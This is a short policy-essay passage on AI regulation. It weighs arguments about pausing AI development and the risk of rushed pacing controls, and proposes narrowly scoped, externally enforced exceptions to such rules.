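KatjaGrace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that a stop would be unlikely to last extremely long because people would remember what they were missing. The first claim depends on how likely a disaster is, so people who think the danger is small will reject it. The second is a fair answer to the fear of losing AI's benefits forever. But if people expect a stop to end once the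 benefits look attractive enough, developers can expect that too, and some will prepare ambitious systems for when it does.

Leaving the rules until later may not preserve flexibility. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that there is no agreed way to control the speed of AI development. If experts don't work out the methods now, policymakers alarmed by progress or accidents may rush into a badly designed one.

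A government can keep some flexibility by writing exceptions into the rule. These should depend on evidence that someone other than the regulator can check, so that the regulator can't use them as an excuse to give in. They could also apply only to projects that start after the rule changes. Developers could then benefit from new evidence about safety, but a company that had built a forbidden system early would gain nothing. The regulator would still be tempted to extend the exception to the finished system, so the law itself would have to set this limit and let someone outside the agency enforce it.
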